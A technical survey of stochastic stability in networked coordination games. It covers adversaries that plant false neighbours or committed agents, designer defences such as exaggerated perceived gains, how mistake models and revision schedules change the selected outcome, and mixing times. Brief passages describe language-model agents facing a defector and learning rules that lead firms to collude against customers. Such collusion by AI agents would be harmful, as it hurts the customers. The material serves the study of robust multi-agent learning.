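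Clusters matter even without false neighbours. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) uses the same coordination game and shows that, if all links count equally, a group can stay on y at an equilibrium when each member has at least a share (1+α)/(2+α) of its links inside the group (about 57% for α = 0.3). Random mistakes can eventually move such a cluster off y, but an adversary needs to intervene less to keep it on y than on a ring, where a y agent at the edge of a stretch has only half its links inside.

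The thresholds also concern only the outcome that noise selects, and the group will sometimes visit all-y even if α is above the threshold. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, point out that learning rules of this kind favour the best outcome in the long run but do not rule out very bad ones along the way. The thresholds do not show how soon an adversary first brings the group to all-y. They also treat the agents' payoffs as fixed, although a designer may be able to change the payoffs as a defence, which Paarporn and colleagues consider in their paper on risk and security.

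Finally, Paarporn and colleagues leave to future work adversaries that change their policy over time, because the group may then have no stationary distribution. Suppose an adversary alternates between attacking, which moves the group to all-y, and withdrawing, with each phase twice as long as the one before. If every phase is long enough for the group to switch conventions, the share of time the group has spent at all-y keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds. Because this share has no long-run value, the method cannot identify a stochastically stable outcome.

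## Can a designer protect the group against every kind of attack at once?

The thresholds in the previous section assume that agents act on fixed payoffs, but a designer who programs the agents can change those payoffs. On the ring of ten with a payoff gain of 0.3, four fixed false neighbours make noise select all-y, but they would fail to do so if the agents behaved as though the gain were 0.5. Paarporn and colleagues analyse this defence in their paper on risk and security, and find that protecting a group against one kind of attack exposes it to another.

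### The perceived gain

The true gain α determines what agents earn, and so how efficient the group is. The designer chooses a perceived gain g, and the agents follow log-linear learning as if two neighbours who both choose x each earned 1+g. Without an adversary, all-x is the stochastically stable outcome on every connected network for any positive g, so exaggerating the gain can do long-run harm only when there is an adversary.

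In a broad attack, the adversary attaches one false neighbour to every agent and chooses whether each one plays x or y. In a focused attack, it turns some, but not all, agents into committed agents and chooses the option each one plays. The risk is one minus the efficiency of the worst stochastically stable outcome, for the most harmful attack on the most vulnerable connected network of at least three agents. For focused attacks, efficiency is relative to the best total the group could still reach given its committed agents.

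Paarporn and colleagues prove that the broad risk is

- 1 − [k/(k+1)] · [1/(1+α)] if g is above (k−1)/k and at most k/(k+1), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- 1 − 1/(1+α) if g is between 1 and 1.5;
- 0 if g is above 1.5.

The focused risk is 1 − (1+α)/(1+g) if g is at least α, and 1 − (1+g)/(1+α) if g is lower. The designer should not set the perceived gain below the true gain, because doing so never lowers the broad risk and always raises the focused risk. For a true gain of 0.5, the options are as follows.

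| Perceived gain | Broad risk | Focused risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0.56 | about 0 |
| Just above 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Just above 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 |

A designer can bring both risks to zero with a single perceived gain only if the true gain is above 1.5. The tradeoff between the two risks is worse when the true gain is smaller. At α = 0.3, the broad risk is 0.62 if the agents act on the true gain, and reducing it to zero raises the focused risk to 0.48.

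### Where the numbers come from

The worst networks for most of these figures are stars, in which one central agent is linked to all the others (the leaves) and the leaves are not linked to one another. The smallest star has two leaves. Suppose g = 0.5, and the adversary gives the centre and one leaf a false neighbour on y and gives the other leaf a false neighbour on x. If all three agents follow their false neighbours, one link yields 1 per agent and the other yields nothing. If all three chose x, each link would yield 1.5 per agent, so the efficiency is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3.

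This split has a potential of 4.5, made up of 1 for the link between the y agents, 2 for their false neighbours and 1.5 for the false neighbour on x. All-x has the same potential, so at high precision the group spends half its time in each state, and the risk measure uses only the worse of the two. A slightly higher perceived gain breaks the tie in favour of all-x, but the adversary can then use a star with three leaves and hold the centre and two leaves on y. Two of the three links then yield 1, so efficiency is 44%. The closer the perceived gain gets to 1, the more y leaves the adversary needs, and the less the one broken link lowers efficiency.

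When g is at least 1, the adversary can't keep the group split. It can only try to convert everyone, which takes at least g false neighbours per link. A group of n agents has n false neighbours and at least n−1 links, so the attack fails if g is above n/(n−1). This threshold is highest for three agents, at 1.5.

In a focused attack, committed agents can exploit this exaggeration. Suppose the centre of a star chooses freely, while five leaves always play y and two always play x. The centre would earn 5 from y and only 3 from x. But if its perceived gain is just above 1.5, it values x at slightly more than 2 × 2.5 = 5, so it chooses x. The group then gets 3/5 of its best possible payoff, a risk of 0.4. If the centre acted on the true gain, it would choose y. More generally, if g = α, the potential is half the group's true total payoff, so noise selects the best outcome possible given the committed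 agents' choices.

High perceived gains also protect against broad attacks that change over time. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* compares a game whose payoffs depend on its history with a fixed reference game in which noise selects all-x. If the payoff to x is never lower than in the reference game and the payoff to y is never higher, the group is at least as likely to be at all-x as in the reference game, at every moment and every precision. When g is above 1.5, the reference game can be one where every agent always has a false neighbour playing y. The result therefore covers any adversary limited to one false neighbour per agent, even if it reacts to everything the group has done.

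### Choosing the perceived gain at random

Paarporn and colleagues also let the designer draw the perceived gain at random. The adversary must choose its attack without knowing the result of the draw, and the risk is the highest average loss that any one attack can cause.

Suppose the true gain is 0.5 and the designer sets the perceived gain to just above 0.5 with probability 60% and to 1 with probability 40%.

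1. The broad attack on the star with three leaves causes a loss of 0.56 at the lower gain but none at the higher. Its average loss is 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.33.
2. Giving all three agents on the smallest star a false neighbour on y works at both gains, but it causes a loss of only 0.33.
3. The most harmful focused attack works only at a gain of 1, where it causes a loss of 0.25. Its average loss is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

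The broad risk is therefore 0.33, the same as with a fixed perceived gain of 1, but the focused risk falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Randomising helps because the most harmful attack at one gain is harmless at another, while an attack that works at several gains does less damage. If the designer chooses randomly between a gain just above 0.5, a gain of 1 and a gain just above 1.5, with probabilities of 33%, 22% and 45%, both risks are about 0.18. With any fixed gain, at least one of the two risks is 0.33 or more.

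Adding more gains to the list never worsens the best achievable trade-off, but Paarporn and colleagues did not determine how much it can improve. The trade-off is between averages over the random draw, so a group that draws a low gain is still as vulnerable as before. The gain may also not stay secret. An agent with one neighbour on each option chooses x over y with odds of exp(βg), so an adversary that knows the precision β and watches for long enough could estimate the gain g and adapt its attack.

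### Planning for the wrong adversary

A designer may instead control who interacts with whom, as in Brandon Collins and Philip Brown's *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*. The designer has m links to distribute among 2m agents. The adversary then attaches k false neighbours, all playing y, wherever it likes. A malicious adversary tries to minimise the group's total payoff, whereas an advertiser tries to get as many agents as possible to play y.

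Relative regret measures how much the designer loses by misjudging the adversary's type. It is the extra total payoff the designer would have had by planning for the actual type, divided by the total payoff it gets with the network it chose.

For example, suppose a network has 200 agents and 100 links, the payoff gain is 0.3, and each agent that plays y incurs a personal penalty of 0.1. Without an adversary, the total payoff is 260 however the links are arranged. The table compares a line of 101 agents, a cluster of 15 agents with nearly every possible link, and 100 separate pairs. In the networks with the line or the cluster, the remaining agents have no links.

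| Network | 20 false neighbours, either type | 50, malicious | 50, advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 258 | 189 | 189 |
| Dense cluster | 258 | 197 | 255 |
| Pairs | 244 | 220 | 220 |

Converting the line takes 41 false neighbours, so an adversary with only 20 cannot do it. Both types of adversary therefore attack unlinked agents instead, at a loss of 0.1 each. Collins and Brown prove that when the adversary is too weak to convert a line, a designer who plans for the malicious type but faces an advertiser loses little, and the relative regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m as the network grows.

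When the adversary has 50 false neighbours, the best of these three networks depends on the adversary's type. A malicious adversary uses 32 of them to convert the dense cluster, because this lowers the total by 61.5. An advertiser would gain only 15 agents that way, so it uses its false neighbours on 50 unlinked agents instead. A designer who plans for malice picks the pairs. If the adversary turns out to be an advertiser, the total is 220 when it could have been 255, a relative regret of 16%. If the designer plans for an advertiser and the adversary is malicious, the relative regret is 12%.

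For this middle range, which here runs from 41 to about 200 false neighbours, Collins and Brown give a general lower bound on the difference between the best totals achievable against each type. It does not directly bound the relative regret, because it does not cover how the network planned for malice performs against an advertiser. Their measure also does not account for how the total is shared, so the dense cluster scores well against an advertiser even though it leaves 185 of the 200 agents with nobody to interact with.

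Other criteria favour different networks. Wang and colleagues find that, without an adversary, log-linear learners coordinate most reliably when every agent has the same number of links, which is not true of a star. In the experiment by El Mir and colleagues, honest language models communicating through a star cooperated 13% of the time when the constant defector was at the centre and 28% when it was a leaf, compared with 50% when all agents heard each other. But full cooperation nearly disappeared on the star even without a defector, so an honest centre is not enough to make that network safe.

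### What these risk figures hide

Both papers use hybrid measures, which assume the most harmful attack but count only the outcomes that noise selects. *Mission Level Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Resource Allocation* (2021) instead takes the worst equilibrium under the worst combination of mistaken beliefs among the agents. By that standard, no perceived gain g would fully protect the coordination game, because all-y is an equilibrium however high g is. With a true gain of 0.5, the risk is therefore at least 1/3 even without an attack. Even when the broad risk is zero, a group that starts at all-y may stay there for a long time.

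The group can also suffer severe harm when the focused risk is zero, because this risk compares the group's payoff only with the best payoff the committed agents still allow. Suppose nine agents on the ring of ten are committed, alternating between x and y, and the free agent has an x agent on each side. With a true gain of 0.5, the free agent chooses x and the total payoff is 6, compared with 30 if all ten agents chose x. The risk is still zero, because the free agent could not have done better.

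The risk figures can be too high for a designer who knows the network. If all ten agents are linked to one another and act on a true gain of 0.5, a broad attack cannot keep even one of them on y. The designer can then leave the perceived gain at 0.5 and face no risk from either kind of attack.

### Limiting or tuning the noise

A designer can also change how agents make mistakes. Singh and Brown propose that agents choose at random only among options whose payoff is within a fixed margin of the best. They study two agents whose contributions to a common goal overlap, with the best possible total set to 1. With a margin of 0.1, every state the pair keeps returning to is worth at least 0.35, and at least one is worth more than 0.6. Log-linear learning has no such lower limit.

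On the ring of ten with α = 0.3, a margin between 2 and 2.6 would work perfectly without an adversary, because an agent could leave all-y, where switching loses it 2, but not all-x, where switching loses it 2.6. With a single false neighbour playing y, the targeted agent loses only 1.6 by leaving all-x, so any margin wide enough for the group to escape all-y also lets it leave all-x.

The designer can also adjust the amount of noise in the agents' choices. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) studies agents that use log-linear learning to divide resources among themselves and may lose communication, for example because of jamming. In its example, one of 100 agents always covers a resource worth 1. Each of the others can choose that resource too, its own resource worth 0.75, or one of many less valuable ones. If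 they cannot see that the first resource is already covered and make no mistakes, they all choose it, and efficiency is 1.3%. At a precision of about 9, where agents sometimes make mistakes, efficiency is 10% without communication and 97% with it.

Hill and colleagues prove that some level of noise always achieves near-optimal efficiency with communication and efficiency above zero without it. But without communication, no rule for setting the noise guarantees a minimum efficiency in every game. If each agent has enough nearly worthless options, a fixed level of noise makes it waste most of its choices on them. Reducing the noise to prevent this makes all the agents return to the resource that is already covered.

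*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that in games like the stag hunt, agents' attitude to risk determines whether noise selects the equilibrium with the highest payoffs or the one with the best worst-case payoff. In the game on the ring, neither option is safer, so agents' attitude to risk makes no difference.

### When agents see only their own payoffs

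All these defences let the designer choose what agents do with their information, but sometimes agents have too little information. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* considers learning rules that use only an agent's own past choices and payoffs. Some of these rules lead to the highest total payoff in a broad class of games if every agent follows them. The paper proves that none of them can do this in every game of that class when one agent always plays the same option.

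The proof uses two three-player games in which the third player is committed. In both, the first player gets 0 from option A and 0.1 from option B, whatever the second player does. In one game, the first player's choice of A lets the second player earn 0.9, so A is best for the group. In the other, the same pair of choices earns the second player nothing, and B is best for the group. The first player sees identical payoffs in both games, so no rule of this kind can lead it to the right choice in both.

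A self-interested agent can also manipulate such a rule by changing its own perceived payoffs, much as a designer changes the perceived gain. Suppose two agents earn 0.5 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 0.8 and its partner gets nothing. A rule that maximises the total leads both to cooperate. But if one agent feeds its rule 0.9 instead of 0.8 for defecting alone, 0.02 instead of 0.5 for mutual cooperation, and 0.01 instead of 0.2 for mutual defection, its lone defection appears to give the highest total. The agents then settle on that outcome, and the manipulator earns 0.8 while its partner gets nothing.

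## Does the selected outcome depend on how agents make mistakes?

The manipulator in the previous section changed payoffs, but an adversary may achieve as much by changing only how often agents make mistakes. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) proves that if mistake rates can differ between states, any outcome that is stable without mistakes can be selected under suitable rates.

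### Rarer mistakes in one state

Their example is a coordination game with two options, here labelled bold and safe. Two agents earn 8 each if both choose bold and 6 each if both choose safe. If their choices differ, the bold agent gets nothing and the safe one gets 4. In each period, every agent plays one option against all the others and chooses the best reply to what those others did in the previous period. Safe is the best reply if more than 40% of the others chose it.

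In a group of ten, leaving all-bold takes four simultaneous mistakes and leaving all-safe takes seven. If every agent errs with the same probability ε, leaving all-bold has a probability of order ε^4 and leaving all-safe has a probability of order ε^7, so noise selects all-safe. If agents instead err with the smaller probability ε^a in states that lead back to all-bold, leaving all-bold has a probability of order ε^(4a), and noise selects all-bold when a is above 7/4. This threshold approaches 3/2 in large groups.

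The table gives approximate odds for the group of ten.

| Mistake rate near all-safe | Mistake rate near all-bold | Likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | All-safe, 1.7 million to 1 |
| 1% | 0.01% | All-bold, 56 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.001% | All-bold, 560,000 to 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.000001% | All-safe, 1,750 to 1 |

In the last two rows, mistakes near all-bold are a thousand times rarer than mistakes near all-safe. Bergin and Lipman point out that a constant ratio like this does not affect which outcome is stochastically stable, because it leaves the exponents at 4 and 7. All-safe is therefore stochastically stable in both rows, but the third row shows that a constant ratio can still decide the outcome at a realistic level of noise.

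Mistakes are plausibly rarer at all-bold. Economists often interpret mistakes as experiments, and agents who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment. Agents who earn 6 may experiment in the hope of earning more.

The general theorem covers any process with finitely many states and almost any way mistakes can affect it. For two stable outcomes, the proof divides a small total mistake rate between them. The group never leaves an outcome that gets none of this total, so giving all of it to one outcome makes the group spend all its time at the other. The share of time at each outcome changes continuously between these two extremes, so every share in between results from some division. Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem to extend this to more outcomes.

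### What an adversary gains by controlling mistakes

An adversary could use this freedom without sending false payoffs or committing any agent to an option. On the ring of ten with a payoff gain of 0.3, log-linear learning selects all-x because leaving all-x has a resistance of 5 and leaving all-y has a resistance of 2. If an adversary makes agents more careful whenever all of them play y, by multiplying their precision by c in that one state, the resistance of leaving all-y rises to 2c. The learning rule then selects all-y if c is above 2.5. At β = 5, the odds are normally 3.3 million to 1 in favour of all-x, but tripling the precision at all-y makes them 148 to 1 in favour of all-y.

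Making agents careless at all-x is less effective. Even if they chose at random whenever everyone played x, y would still have to spread past eight more agents, each giving up 0.3. The total of 2.4 exceeds the 2 needed to leave all-y, so the group would stay close to all-x most of the time. To succeed this way, the adversary would also have to cause mistakes in mixed states.

Bergin and Lipman suggest that people make more calculation errors in complex situations. An adversary might therefore influence error rates just by making some situations harder to understand than others.

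### Mistakes that take effort to avoid

Bergin and Lipman concluded that a theory of how noise selects outcomes needs to explain why mistakes happen. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000) gives an explanation in which agents can make fewer mistakes by taking more care, but care lowers their payoff, and eliminating mistakes altogether would lower it infinitely. Each agent reduces its mistake probability until the payoff it would lose by taking the care needed for a further reduction equals the payoff it would gain from making fewer mistakes.

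With one of their cost functions, the mistake probability is δ/(δ + L), where L is the average payoff lost in a mistake and δ is the weight of the cost of care. In the bold-safe game, an agent who switches to the other option by mistake loses an average payoff of 4 at all-bold and 6 at all-safe. With δ = 0.01, the mistake probabilities are 0.25% and 0.17%. As δ shrinks, both go to zero but their ratio approaches 2/3, so the exponents stay the same and noise still selects all-safe.

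In symmetric games with two options, the conclusion holds even without a constant ratio. Agents must make more mistakes to leave the risk-dominant outcome, and each mistake there lowers their payoff more, so they take more care to avoid mistakes.

This reverses the argument about experiments. Agents at all-bold earn more but would lose less by deviating, so mistakes are rarer there if their rate depends on what agents earn, and more common if it depends on what they would lose. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from this dependence on losses, not from the effort of being careful. The dispute is therefore about whether a mistake is an accident, which probably depends on the loss, or a deliberate experiment, which may depend on how satisfied the agent is.

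In games where players have different roles, van Damme and Weibull need two further conditions. One is that multiplying the loss from a mistake by a constant does not make the mistake negligibly rare compared with the original. Suppose that if both players choose L, the first earns 5 and the second earns 1. If both choose R, each earns 2, and otherwise they get nothing. When all mistakes are of comparable probability and players respond to samples of past play, noise selects L. But the second player loses only 1 by deviating from L, while any other deviation from an equilibrium loses at least 2. If mistakes that lose 1 are common enough compared with the rest, the group leaves L more easily than R, and noise selects R.

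The other condition is that the mistakes of different players are comparable. Suppose the first population earns 2 at the first equilibrium and 1 at the second, the second population earns the reverse, and only the second population makes mistakes. Those mistakes must fill two-thirds of a sample to move the first population off the first equilibrium, but only one-third to move it back. The selected outcome is therefore the first equilibrium, which the population that never errs prefers.

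Log-linear learning lies outside this model because its mistake probabilities fall exponentially with the loss, which corresponds to a finite cost of eliminating mistakes. A mistake that loses 6 is about exp(−2β) times as likely as one that loses 4, and this ratio goes to zero as the precision β rises. Van Damme and Weibull's reply therefore does not explain why log-linear learning and uniform mistakes so often select the same outcome.

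### When different kinds of noise agree

In *How Noise Matters*, Blume argues that leaving the source of mistakes unexplained is acceptable only if the results do not depend too much on the kind of noise. He found that in large groups with two options, the usual outcome is still selected if mistakes satisfy a symmetry condition. Roughly, the chance of a mistake may depend on how much payoff the agent loses by making it, but not on which option the agent is leaving.

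The bold-safe game shows why. Suppose a large group revises one agent at a time, and each agent's payoff is an average over its opponents. When the group starts at all-bold, the payoff an agent loses by making a mistake is 4 at first and falls steadily to zero once 40% of the group has switched. When the group starts at all-safe, the loss is 6 at first and falls at the same pace, reaching zero once 60% has switched. For a group of N agents, the two kinds of noise give the following resistances.

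| Kind of mistake | Leaving all-bold | Leaving all-safe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.4N | 0.6N |
| Log-linear | 0.8N | 1.8N |

The path out of all-safe includes every loss on the path out of all-bold, plus some larger ones. Any rule therefore selects all-safe if it makes mistakes with larger losses at least as rare as those with smaller losses, whichever option they involve. By the same reasoning, such a rule selects all-x on the ring. The first mistake loses 2.6 at all-x and 2 at all-y, and leaving all-x then requires eight more mistakes, while leaving all-y requires none.

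The agreement can fail when the players' payoffs differ. In the game with options L and R, suppose that at each step one of the two agents, chosen at random, replies to the other's latest choice. With uniform mistakes, one mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, and the agents spend half their time at each. With log-linear learning, leaving L has a resistance of 1 and leaving R has a resistance of 2, so only R is stochastically stable. The agents earn a total of 4 at R, compared with 6 at L.

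### Selection under every revision schedule

The timing of revisions can matter as much as the mistakes. In the load-balancing games, simultaneous revision made every allocation stochastically stable. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2015), in *Robust stochastic stability*, call an outcome robustly stochastically stable if it is stochastically stable under any revision schedule and any way of breaking ties.

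In symmetric games with two options, log-linear choice robustly selects the outcome with the highest potential if each option becomes more attractive as more of the other agents choose it. Coordination games in which everyone interacts with everyone else meet this condition, but load-balancing games do not, because a machine becomes less attractive as more agents use it. For uniform mistakes, a weaker form of the condition is enough.

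Alós-Ferrer and Netzer fix the kind of mistake and vary the schedule, while Blume varies the kind of mistake, so their guarantees complement each other. Neither covers an adversary that can choose a different mistake rate for each state.

### Payoffs that change with the history of play

The usual analysis also assumes that payoffs stay fixed. The previous section used a result from *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* that compares a game with changing payoffs to a fixed reference game, in which the payoff to x is never higher, and the payoff to y never lower, than in the changing game. The proof runs the two games side by side with shared randomness.

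1. Both groups start from the same joint choice. At each step, the same agent revises in both.
2. A single random number between 0 and 1 determines both choices. In each game, the agent plays x if the number is below its probability of choosing x there.
3. Suppose everyone who plays x in the reference game also plays x in the actual game. The revising agent then finds x at least as attractive in the actual game, so its probability of choosing x is at least as high.
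4. If the random number makes it play x in the reference game, it therefore plays x in the actual game too. The supposition in step 3 remains true after every revision.

Whenever the reference group is at all-x, so is the actual group. Each group taken alone still follows log-linear learning, so at any given time the actual group is at least as likely to be at all-x as the reference group. For example, if the payoff gain on the ring of ten varies unpredictably but never falls below 0.3, the long-run probability that the actual group is at all-x is at least about 89% at β = 2.

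The comparison uses a reference game based on the lowest gain in the history. If an adversary can make the gain negative even occasionally, that game no longer selects all-x, and the argument guarantees nothing. The argument also fails against the adversary that triples the agents' precision at all-y, because this has the same effect as tripling the payoffs, which raises the payoff to y from 2 to 6.

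Payoffs can change in response to agents' choices, as in an epidemic where agents on a network choose whether to wear masks. A masked agent earns q + I from each masked neighbour, where q is at most 1 and I is the share of people infected, and an unmasked agent earns 1 from each unmasked neighbour. Masks reduce infection, which reduces the incentive to wear them. Let r be the recovery rate divided by the infection rate when everyone wears a mask. If r is below 1, the disease persists even when everyone is masked, and the infected share eventually stays at or above 1 − r. Wearing a mask therefore remains the better convention if q is above r. For example, if r = 0.8 and q = 0.85, at least 20% of people are infected in the long run, so a masked agent earns at least 1.05 per masked neighbour, compared with 1 per unmasked neighbour for an unmasked agent, and mask-wearing is the convention selected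 under noise.

The paper itself states the condition as q + r > 1, which appears to mix up the infected and uninfected shares. With r = 0.8, that condition would allow q = 0.3, but masks might then be worth only 0.5 per neighbour.

Collins, Xu and Brown (2022), in *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments*, extend the comparison beyond log-linear learning to any rule that meets three conditions: agents revise one at a time, an agent's choice depends only on what each option would now earn it, and raising an option's payoff never makes the agent less likely to choose it. The uniform-error rule meets these conditions, but imitation of past successes does not, because the agent's choice depends on what it remembers. One application is to firms that decide whether to share information about cyberattacks as the value of that information changes.

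### Agents that seek or avoid risk

Differences in how agents evaluate uncertain payoffs can also change the selected outcome. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* replaces an option's average payoff with

(1/θ) · log(average of exp(θ · payoff)).

A positive θ gives more weight to high payoffs and describes a risk-seeking agent, while a negative θ gives more weight to low payoffs and describes a risk-averse one. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

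In the stag hunt, hunting hare always gives a player 3, while hunting stag gives 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. For a large group with random matching, the paper's formulas imply the following selections.

| Risk parameter θ | Uniform mistakes | Log-linear mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.61 | Hare | Hare |
| Between 0.61 and 0.90 | Stag | Hare |
| Above 0.90 | Stag | Stag |

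At the first threshold, θ = 0.61, an agent is indifferent between a certain payoff of 3 and a coin flip between 4 and 0, which averages 2. Uniform mistakes therefore select stag only if agents like risk enough to prefer the coin flip.

In the middle row, leaving hare takes fewer mistakes than leaving stag, but agents lose more payoff by making them. The number of mistakes determines which outcome is selected when mistakes are uniform, and the payoff loss determines it when they are log-linear. This conflict cannot arise in the bold-safe game with ordinary averages, where the outcome that takes more mistakes to leave also takes a larger payoff loss to leave.

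The conflict does not arise when one option's payoff is at least as high as the other's both when agents agree and when they disagree, and strictly higher in at least one of these cases. The paper proves that large groups then select that option, whatever the agents' attitude to risk and under both kinds of mistake. Option x in the running example meets this condition.

### Agents that test hypotheses about each other

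In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, players deviate mainly when they are dissatisfied. Each player holds a belief about how the others behave and plays a near-best reply to it for many rounds. The player occasionally tests whether the belief fits what it has observed. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still explore by drawing a new one, with probability ξ^f(u), where ξ is a small number, u is the payoff the player expects and f is an increasing function.

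A player with a high payoff rarely explores. The player with the lowest f(u) is the most likely to upset an equilibrium, because its new behaviour can make everyone else's beliefs fail their tests. Noise therefore selects the approximate equilibrium at which the lowest f(u) is as high as possible.

With f(u) = u, the hypothesis testers hunt stag because they explore less when they earn more, as in Bergin and Lipman's argument about experiments. If ξ = 0.01, a player explores with probability 10^−8 when both hunt stag and 10^−6 when both hunt hare. Log-linear learners select hare in the same game because they are less likely to make a mistake that loses more, and deviating loses 1 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare.

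A player can exploit this rule by exploring more. Suppose one player earns 2 at the opera and 1 at the football, and the other earns the reverse. If both use f(u) = u, noise selects both outcomes. If the second player uses f(u) = u − 0.1, the lower of the two players' values is 0.9 at the opera and 1 at the football, so noise selects the football. The player who explores more gains because it explores less often when it gets its preferred outcome. In van Damme and Weibull's version of this game, where a population's mistakes occurred at a fixed rate and pushed the other population to change its behaviour, the population that never erred got its preferred outcome.

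An adversary could go further by exploring often at any outcome it wants to prevent. In the stag hunt, suppose it explores with probability ξ at stag and ξ^5 at hare, while the honest player keeps f(u) = u. This breaks the assumption that exploration falls as payoffs rise, but the resistances are calculated in the same way. The lower of the two players' exponents is 1 at stag and 3 at hare, so a single adversary can make hare the stochastically stable outcome.

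*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the selection result to games whose circumstances change over time and to players who see only noisy signals of what others do. The paper applies it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can respond to recent signals of each other's output. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, suitable learning parameters ensure that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive, meaning that the least profitable firm earns more than the least profitable firm would in the one-period equilibrium. Remembering a longer history never reduces the lowest value of f that noise selects.

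For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. Suppose two firms have no production costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. At the one-period equilibrium, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they share the monopoly output, each produces 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. The selected outcome is better for both learners but worse for their customers, whose payoffs do not affect the learning rule.

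## How long does selection by noise take?

A long-run prediction is useful only if the group reaches the predicted outcome while it is still operating. For log-linear learners in a game with a potential function, the expected wait grows roughly as exp(β × barrier), where β is the learners' precision and the barrier is the smallest drop in potential that the group must accept to move from its present convention to a better one. Each extra unit of barrier therefore multiplies the expected wait by about 7 when β = 2 and by about 148 when β = 5.

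### The same ten agents on two networks

Suppose ten agents with a payoff gain of 0.3 all start on y. On the ring, the barrier is 2, which is the loss from a single mistake.

On the complete network, where every agent has the other nine as neighbours, a single mistake gives no other agent a reason to switch. When k agents play x, the next one to switch gives up 9 − k and gets 1.3k, a loss of 9 − 2.3k. The first four agents to switch lose 9, 6.7, 4.4 and 2.1, and the fifth is the first to gain. The barrier is the sum of the four losses, 22.2.

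At β = 2, the ring takes a few hundred revisions in total to reach all-x, while the complete network takes about 6 × 10^17. At a million revisions a second across the group, that is less than a thousandth of a second for the ring and about 19,000 years for the complete network.

Much of this difference arises because agents' payoffs here are summed over their neighbours. An agent surrounded by y tries x in 1.8% of its revisions on the ring, but in only one in 66 million on the complete network, where this mistake lowers its payoff 4.5 times as much. Some models average payoffs over neighbours instead, which divides every loss by the number of neighbours.

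| Ten agents, α = 0.3, starting at all-y | Ring | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, payoffs summed | 2 | 22.2 |
| Revisions to reach all-x at β = 2, payoffs summed | A few hundred | 6 × 10^17 |
| Barrier, payoffs averaged | 1 | 2.5 |
| Revisions to reach all-x at a 1.8% error rate, payoffs averaged | A few hundred | About 1,600 |

With averaging, the complete network is only several times slower than the ring, but the gap widens again as the group grows. With 100 agents, the averaged barrier is 22 on the complete network and still 1 on the ring.

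### Mixing time and metastability

The mixing time of a Markov chain measures how long its starting state affects its later distribution. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, define it as the number of steps after which, from any start, the probability of every set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. They prove that in potential games with a barrier, the mixing time grows as exp(β × barrier) when β is large. The relevant barrier is the highest one on the way to a state at least as good. It is 2 for the ring above and 22.2 for the complete network.

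Without a barrier, the waiting time need not grow with the precision β. If every agent has an option that is best whatever the others do, each agent chooses that option with probability at least 1/m each time it revises, where m is its number of options. The mixing time then has an upper bound that does not depend on β, although this bound can still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

For coordination games, Auletta and colleagues also give a bound that covers any network and any precision. It depends on the network's cutwidth. When the agents are placed in a line, some number of links pass over each gap between neighbours. The cutwidth is the largest of these numbers, in the ordering that makes that largest number as small as possible. If agents switch in that order, the number of links joining agents on different options never exceeds the cutwidth. The cutwidth is 2 for a ring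 and 25 for a complete network of ten agents. When α = 0.3, the bound grows as exp(β × 2.3 × cutwidth), so the exponent is 4.6β for the ring and 57.5β for the complete network. The bound ranks the two networks correctly but greatly overstates both waits.

They prove a sharper bound for the ring when x and y are equally good. They compare two copies of the group that use the same random draws and show that the number of agents on which the copies disagree shrinks, on average, at every step. At β = 2, the bound on the mixing time is about 100 revisions per agent for ten agents and 230 for a thousand.

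When mixing is slow, a metastable distribution can describe what the group does in the meantime. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, call a distribution over states metastable if a group that starts from it stays within a small error of it for a long time. The pseudo-mixing time is how long the group takes to get close to such a distribution from a given start. On the ring of ten with α = 0.3 and β = 5, the group leaves all-y with probability 1 in 22,000 at each step, so the prediction that everyone plays y is accurate to within five percentage points for about 1,100 steps. Reaching all-x takes about 39,000 steps on average.

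From a mixed start, a ring soon settles near all-x or all-y, with odds that depend on the start. When the options are equally good, Auletta and colleagues find that the chance of settling on x is close to the share of agents who began on it. When x is better, a few agents starting on x can be enough to make all-x the likely outcome. At β = 5 and α = 0.3, starting with three adjacent x agents out of ten leads to all-x about 98% of the time, compared with roughly 30% when the options are equal.

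On a complete network with equal options and high enough precision, a large initial majority determines which convention the group adopts. The group then keeps that convention for a time that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of agents. Predicting its behaviour over any realistic period therefore requires knowing its initial state, which the stationary distribution does not reflect.

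### Which networks are fast?

The economist Glenn Ellison raised the question of waiting times in 1993. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, recount that he compared a complete network with a ring where agents interact only with those within a fixed distance. Selection by noise was very quick on the ring and very slow on the complete network. Ellison concluded that noise can determine the outcome when people interact with a few neighbours, but that history determines it when everyone interacts with everyone.

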